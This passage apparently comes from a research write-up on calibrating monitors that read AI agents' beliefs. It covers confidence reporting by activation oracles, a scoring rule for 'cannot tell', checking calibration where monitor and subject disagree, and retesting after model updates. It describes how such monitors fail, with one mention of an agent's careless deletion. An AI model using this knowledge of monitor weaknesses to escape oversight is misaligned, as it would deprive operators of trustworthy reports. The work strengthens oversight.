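An operator has to decide whether to act on a report, so the monitor's confidence should be calibrated, meaning that reports given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Confidence should also be higher for right reports than for wrong ones. A monitor that attached its average accuracy to every report would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the operator decide which reports to check.

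Asking a monitor to state its confidence as a number doesn't work, at least with activation oracles. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found that one oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Listing the possible answers and comparing the probabilities the oracle gave them worked much better, raising accuracy from 41% to 65% for one oracle and from 22% to 59% for another. For every oracle, the most confident half of the answers was right at least 90% of the time. For a belief report, the list should include "has not considered it" and "cannot tell", because a monitor that must choose between "live" and "test copy" will always name one of them.

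Developers should check calibration separately on cases where the monitor disagrees with the subject. The monitor at the start of this section could attach 97% confidence to every report and be almost perfectly calibrated overall, yet correctly report only 35% of the beliefs it disagrees with.

A monitor will answer "cannot tell" only if doing so sometimes scores better than guessing. Suppose a correct report earns 1 point, "cannot tell" earns 0 and a wrong report loses c points. A report with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above c / (1 + c). With c = 4, the monitor should give a report only when it is more than 80% sure. The developer can set c according to how much harm a wrong report would do. The developer should also publish how often the monitor answers "cannot tell", since a monitor that always did so would never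 be wrong.

A monitor that answers "cannot tell" should also give a reason. If the reason is "The log doesn't show whether the agent opened the settings file", the operator knows where to look next. If it is "The agent opened the file but shows no sign of a belief about what the database is", it describes the agent and may explain a careless deletion.

These figures hold only for the pair of models tested. An update to the subject changes its beliefs and behavior, so the recorded beliefs go out of date. Updating the monitor changes its own answers, and therefore which cases count as disagreements. For example, if the new monitor has learned about a change to a software library and the subject hasn't, they will disagree on questions where the subject and the old monitor agreed. The tester therefore has to record the monitor's own answers again before calculating a new substitution rate.

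Activation readers need particular care. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs seem to keep working on related versions of the same model, but they didn't study this closely. The best layer to read can also differ greatly between models. One of Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp's oracles was 6% accurate when reading from halfway through the network and 41% accurate when reading from three quarters of the way through.

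With longer training, Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoders got better at revealing hidden words but worse at revealing when a book was written. A developer who retested only on hidden words would have missed the decline, so each retest should cover every cell and control. The operator should also be able to see which versions of the two models the published figures apply to.
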